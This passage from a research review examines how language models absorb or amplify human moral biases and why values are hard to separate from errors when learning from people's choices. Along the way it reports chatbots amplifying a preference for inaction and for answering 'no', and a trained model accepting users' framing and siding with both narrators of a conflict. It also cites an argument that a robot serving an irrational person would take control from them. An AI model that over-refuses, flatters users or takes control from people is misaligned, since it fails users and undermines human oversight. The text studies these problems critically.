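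Researchers do not seem to have tested language models for aversion to the unnatural or to playing God. Waytz and Young's comparison of a risky established procedure with a safer new one would be easy to adapt for this purpose.

### Tracing an error to its source

Each of the three outcomes suggests a different source, and a different comparison that could confirm it.

| Outcome | Example | Likely source | Comparison that would test it |
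|---|---|---|---|
| A human error reproduced | Blaming driverless cars more than drivers | Human text, or raters who share the error | The base model and the chatbot |
| A human error amplified | Preferring inaction more strongly than people do | Fine-tuning that strengthens a leaning | The raters, the model that scores answers and the chatbot |
| An error people don't make | Answering "no" to logically opposite questions | Fine-tuning, or the answer format | The base model and the chatbot, and fixed answers against free text |

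When a language model makes the same moral error as people, it is hard to tell from that alone whether the error came from the training text or from fine-tuning, because the people who write the text and the people who rate the answers probably both make it. The error comes from the text if the base model already makes it, and from something in the fine-tuning if only the chatbot does.

The Llama comparison supports the second explanation for omission bias. It also suggests that fine-tuning in general does not cause the bias, because Centaur was fine-tuned too and did not acquire it. Centaur learned to predict what people choose, whereas a chatbot learns to give answers that people rate highly. People may prefer cautious answers from a chatbot even when they would act themselves.

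Even a slight preference for caution in the ratings could produce the amplified bias, because training of the kind that Shapira and colleagues analysed can greatly magnify such a preference. Cheung's study did not measure the raters' preferences, so this explanation is untested. To test it, a researcher could ask raters to compare answers that recommend action with answers that recommend inaction, for both versions of each dilemma. Scoring the same answers with the reward model, and then questioning the finished chatbot, would show at which step the preference grew.

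The bias towards "no" is harder to attribute to human opinion, since people don't have it, but raters could still cause it. A rater usually judges answers to one version of a question, and "no" may sound responsible in each version. The contradiction appears only when someone compares the versions. Maier, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect such biases. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests could also make it more likely to say "no".

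The Llama comparison has two weaknesses. Base models often follow instructions poorly, and one that chose answers almost at random would show no bias. So the base model's result is informative only if its answers varied sensibly from one dilemma to the next. The comparison also treats fine-tuning as one step, though it includes training on example answers, training on ratings, and safety training. Separating their effects would require copies of the model saved after each step, or several copies, each trained with a different step left out.

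It also concerns a single family of models from 2024. GPT-5.6-Luna tends to affirm, which is the opposite of the old bias towards "no", so later training methods may have changed the problem. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on the Claude, GPT and Gemini models that Huang tested, because the developers have not released the base versions.

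## Methods for keeping known errors out of a learned value model

When most judges share an error, developers cannot remove it by collecting more judgments of the same kind. They have to change how they ask the questions, how they train the model on the answers, or what they assume about the people who answered.

### Randomising wording and order

Developers who want to know how wrong people think it is to divert a trolley can ask half the judges about killing one person and the other half about saving five, and show each judge the cases in a random order. If the first wording makes every rating eight points too high and the second makes it eight points too low, the errors cancel in the average as noise does, though individual ratings are no more accurate. In the earlier example, with a shared bias of 8 points and noise of 20, the average of 100 judges had an expected error of 8.2. Choosing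 each judge's wording at random would reduce that to about 2.2.

Researchers do not seem to have compared a value model trained on judgments with randomised wording to one trained on judgments with a single wording. The case for randomising is therefore only that the errors should cancel when averaged, which assumes that the two wordings mislead people by equal amounts in opposite directions. If one raises ratings by eight points and the other lowers them by two, the average is still three points too high, and developers who do not know the correct rating cannot detect the error.

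Different wordings of a question can also produce answers too far apart to average sensibly. The economist Maureen Cropper and her colleagues asked people to choose between saving 100 lives now and saving a larger number in 100 years, and concluded that people value one life today as much as 45 lives a century from now. But when people compare one death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, most call them equally bad. If half the judges answered each question, the ordinary average would be 23 future lives for one present life and the geometric average (the square root of 45 × 1) would be about 7, and neither figure would match the answers to either question.

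A language model also takes the question's wording as input. Even with randomised data, it can learn that people favour the sure programme when a question mentions lives saved and the gamble when it mentions deaths, and reproduce both answers. To prevent this, developers would have to attach the combined answer to every version of the question, so that the model learns to give the same answer whatever the wording.

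### Requiring one answer to equivalent questions

Developers can check whether a model ignores wording by asking it both versions of a question. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), for example, scores models from 0 to 1 by how often they make the same choice after the two options swap places. A model that always picks the option listed first scores 0.

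How consistent a model looks depends on what the tester changes. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), models from five families gave the same moral verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. With so few pairs, the true rate for any one model could differ by about 20 points. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), switching between descriptions in terms of gains and losses changed the category of a model's recommendation 37% of the time with standard templates and 34% with conversational prompts. Repeating the same description also produced some disagreement, but substantially less. A model that passes a test with ordinary paraphrases may therefore still fail on the disease problem.

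Training can improve one kind of consistency without the others. *Consistency Is Not Validity* describes a model trained on moral arguments that it scored itself. After training, its verdicts depended less on the order of presentation, but it accepted the user's framing of a problem more often (7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%). Scoring by a separate, fixed judge model also showed an increase. When the test presented a conflict from each side in turn, the trained model sided with the narrator both times in 44% of cases, about as often as before. Without any training, four well-chosen examples in the prompt made the original model about as consistent under reordering as the trained one, and reduced its siding with both narrators to 27%.

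Consistency also doesn't determine which answer a model should give, since a model passes the test whether it always chooses the sure programme or always chooses the gamble. Someone must still decide which questions are equivalent. The two versions of the disease problem are equivalent by arithmetic. But training a model to give the same verdict on the push and the switch would build in the view that it makes no difference whether a death is a means or a side effect.

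### Modelling the mistakes

A more ambitious approach treats a person's choices as the joint product of values and errors, and tries to infer both. It comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what someone values from what they do. The usual version assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of each option's value. Occasional mistakes then have little effect on the inference. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people err systematically, and repeated mistakes distort the inference. If someone smokes every day while wishing they could stop, the program infers that they value smoking.

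*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) included particular errors in its model of how people choose. One was hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, which makes people abandon their plans when a temptation is close. The program estimated a person's biases and preferences at the same time.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) then tested whether a program could learn the errors without being told what to look for. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less exactly than a conventional algorithm, and the resulting loss far outweighed the gain. They recommended combining learning with what researchers already know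 about human biases.

A known bias can make values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward they want more, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they want more.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how to infer the goals of someone whose errors change as they learn to pursue those goals. They prove that some methods have guarantees and that in other cases none is possible. Their results assume that the learner improves, which is harder to assume about moral judgment, where people rarely get clear feedback.

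*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how standard methods for learning values can mistake a means for something people value in itself. People often choose things for what they expect to follow, as when a buyer prefers a car that will age well, and a system that pursues the means for its own sake can go badly wrong. This problem applies closely to moral heuristics. A rule against betrayal is useful largely because it protects trust, but a model that learned to value the rule in itself would apply it even to airbags, where it doesn't serve that purpose.

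In principle, developers could extend the approach of Evans and colleagues to moral judgments. They could estimate how much extra blame people attach to harm done by acting, then leave that amount out when they use the model. The procedure would work the same way whether the extra blame was a bias or a sound conviction about responsibility.

### Why choices cannot separate values from errors

The airbag study shows the difficulty in miniature. Most participants preferred the first car, with a 2% risk of death, to the second, with a 1% risk from the impact and a 0.01% risk from the airbag. Count an ordinary death as 1 and a death by airbag as w. A fully rational person chooses the first car only if

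0.01 + 0.0001w > 0.02

which means that w must be more than 100. Someone who applies a rule against betrayal where it doesn't belong needs no such weight. They may think all deaths equally bad and still choose the first car. The table adds two less plausible explanations that predict the same choice.

| What the person values | How they choose | Car that serves their values better |
|---|---|---|
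| Avoiding death by airbag, at more than 100 times the weight of other deaths | Rationally | The first |
| Survival, whatever the cause of death | By a misfiring rule against betrayal | The second |
| Dying in a crash | As if they wanted to survive, with the same misfiring rule | The first |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Either |

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a set of values combined with a planner, which stands for everything that turns values into behaviour, including the person's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any values, some planner connects the two, because a planner may ignore the values and simply produce the behaviour. Watching the person for longer does not help identify their values, since the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

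Probability theory gives the same result. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if one of them predicts it better:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the choices if the person values w > 100 ÷ probability of the choices if the person errs)

When both explanations predict every choice equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds never change. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory, but a machine buying a car for someone needs the true explanation.

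Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any complete explanation must be able to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The explanations that a person values doing exactly what they do, or values nothing, are barely longer than this minimum. Simplicity favours these useless explanations over a sensible one, which has to include much more, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite, because reversing both the values and the planner that turns them into behaviour adds almost nothing to the program.

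Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible explanation is long, and they label that claim a conjecture. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the sensible explanation the shortest. They also acknowledge that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. They attribute this agreement to shared "normative assumptions", beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. Developers would have to give a learned value model some assumptions of this kind.

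### What could break the tie

One option is to assume that the goal is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a server who gets a payoff of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, so the server's choices help reveal the server's beliefs. If developers assume that people buy airbags only to survive crashes, a preference for the first car must be an error, and they can estimate its size.

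Further choices can make an explanation less credible without refuting it. If the chance of death by airbag were 1 in 100,000, a rational person who still preferred the first car would need a weight above 1,000, and at 1 in a million, a weight above 10,000. Someone who chose the first car every time would look much more like they were following a rule or neglecting probability than acting on a fixed dread of airbags. Their dread might be unlimited, but few people would accept that description of themselves.

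Researchers can also change a person's circumstances. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers users with confirmation bias, who learn more from evidence that supports what they already think. From observation alone, a biased user can look identical to an unbiased one in an environment with differently scaled rewards, but intervening can provide the evidence needed to tell them apart. Koehler and Gershoff's comparison without the betrayal was an intervention of this kind, though it could not show whether participants would defend the betrayal's influence on them.

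The most direct evidence would come from showing people the numbers and asking whether they stand by their choice. A researcher could explain that choosing the first car means accepting 100 more deaths from impact in 10,000 crashes to prevent one death by airbag. Nobody seems to have done this with the airbag problem. People who withdrew the choice would be rejecting it as an error, while those who kept it would give us more reason to treat the weight they put on airbag deaths as a value, although they might only be defending their first reaction.

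This evidence still depends on the assumption that people's verdicts after seeing the sum represent their values better than their first choices do. Most people would probably accept that, but Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of relying on people's judgments of their own rationality, because those judgments vary with culture and with how an issue is presented. Even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

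Where the tie remains, a machine can still choose cautiously. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) reports that most existing methods pick an arbitrary set of values that fits the data and treat it as correct. It proposes choosing the option whose worst possible loss, across all the values that fit, is smallest. In 10,000 serious crashes, buying the first car for someone who values all deaths equally causes 99 extra deaths, while buying the second car for someone with weight w causes a loss equivalent to w − 100 deaths. The rule therefore recommends the second car if developers assume that the weight is below 199, and the first car if they set no upper limit, so here too the answer depends on an assumption about values.

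### Learning from reflection and from principles

Developers could train a model on the judgments people reach after thinking, instead of correcting their first reactions. The best-known account of that process is John Rawls's reflective equilibrium. People start with their judgments about cases and principles that seem to explain them. Where the two conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure, and continue until their judgments and principles fit together. In the wide version, they also consider background theories, which could include psychological theories about bias.

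*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this to chatbots. It compares some of the data developers collect to a person's unexamined reactions, and says developers should filter that data for quality, consistency and bias. They would then adjust the remaining judgments, written principles and background theories to fit one another until they had a stable policy. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could help by comparing principles, producing counterexamples and pointing out inconsistent judgments, but warns that fluent reasoning does not prove moral reliability.

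Reflection removes fewer errors than these proposals need it to. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's delay experiment, people who had to stop and think showed order effects as large as everyone else's. Principles can also conflict with judgments about cases, and it may be unclear which to revise. Sunstein notes that people reject a policy that counts each old person as worth significantly less than each young one, yet many choose to save 100 young people over 105 old ones. A model might therefore save a different group depending on whether it was trained on the principle or on the choices.

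Whoever chooses what people reflect on also has a large influence on the judgments a model would learn. In a pilot study by Tetlock, most participants at first agreed with Leon Kass's arguments against biotechnology. Their opposition to designer babies fell when they considered a future in which China had raised its average IQ to 165 through genetic modification and come to dominate high technology. They may have learned that their objection was weaker than they thought, or they may have responded to a frightening description.

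Peter Singer's more basic objection is that a moral theory need not fit people's intuitions the way a scientific theory must fit measurements, because those intuitions may only reflect how their society brought them up. He thinks the wide version of reflective equilibrium avoids this problem because it lets people reject any intuition, or even all of them. But it then gives developers much less guidance about when to stop rejecting them.

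People who reflect carefully may still settle on incompatible values. *Justice After Identity* warns that a single moderate answer can hide several distinct groups of opinion. Training a value model on one reflective consensus could therefore remove real disagreements along with the errors.

### The objection that correction imposes a moral theory

All these methods require somebody, probably the developer, to decide what counts as an error. Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, accept that people use moral heuristics but dispute Sunstein's view of when the rule about betrayal misfires. If a developer sided with Sunstein and removed the rule, the system would choose the second car for everyone, including people who had seen the sum and still preferred the first. A utilitarian developer could go much further and classify retribution, or the reluctance to push the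 man off the bridge, as biases to remove.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more serious danger. Building on earlier arguments that a robot should not always obey a person who chooses badly, they argue that a robot trying to serve an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. They note that their mathematics does not yet represent self-determination, so nothing in it counts against taking control.

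Developers who leave the judgments uncorrected still rely on an assumption, however, because choices never determine values without one. A model that treats choices as rational infers that the people in the airbag study consider one death by airbag worse than 100 other deaths. Few of them can have meant that, and a system acting on it would let more of them die.

Shuffling the order of cases assumes only that order is irrelevant, which hardly anyone disputes, but removing all omission bias assumes a contested view about responsibility. Developers could follow Pizarro and Uhlmann's standard and remove only the errors that the judges themselves disown. They could then drop the Moral Machine visitors' preference for high-status characters, which the visitors mostly rejected on the sliders, and keep their preference for the young.

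A drawback of this restraint is that any prejudice people defend after reflection would stay in the model. It would also mean treating the same pattern differently in different people. In Pizarro and Uhlmann's example, the model would have to correct the judgments of the liberal managers, who disowned them, but not those of the conservative managers.
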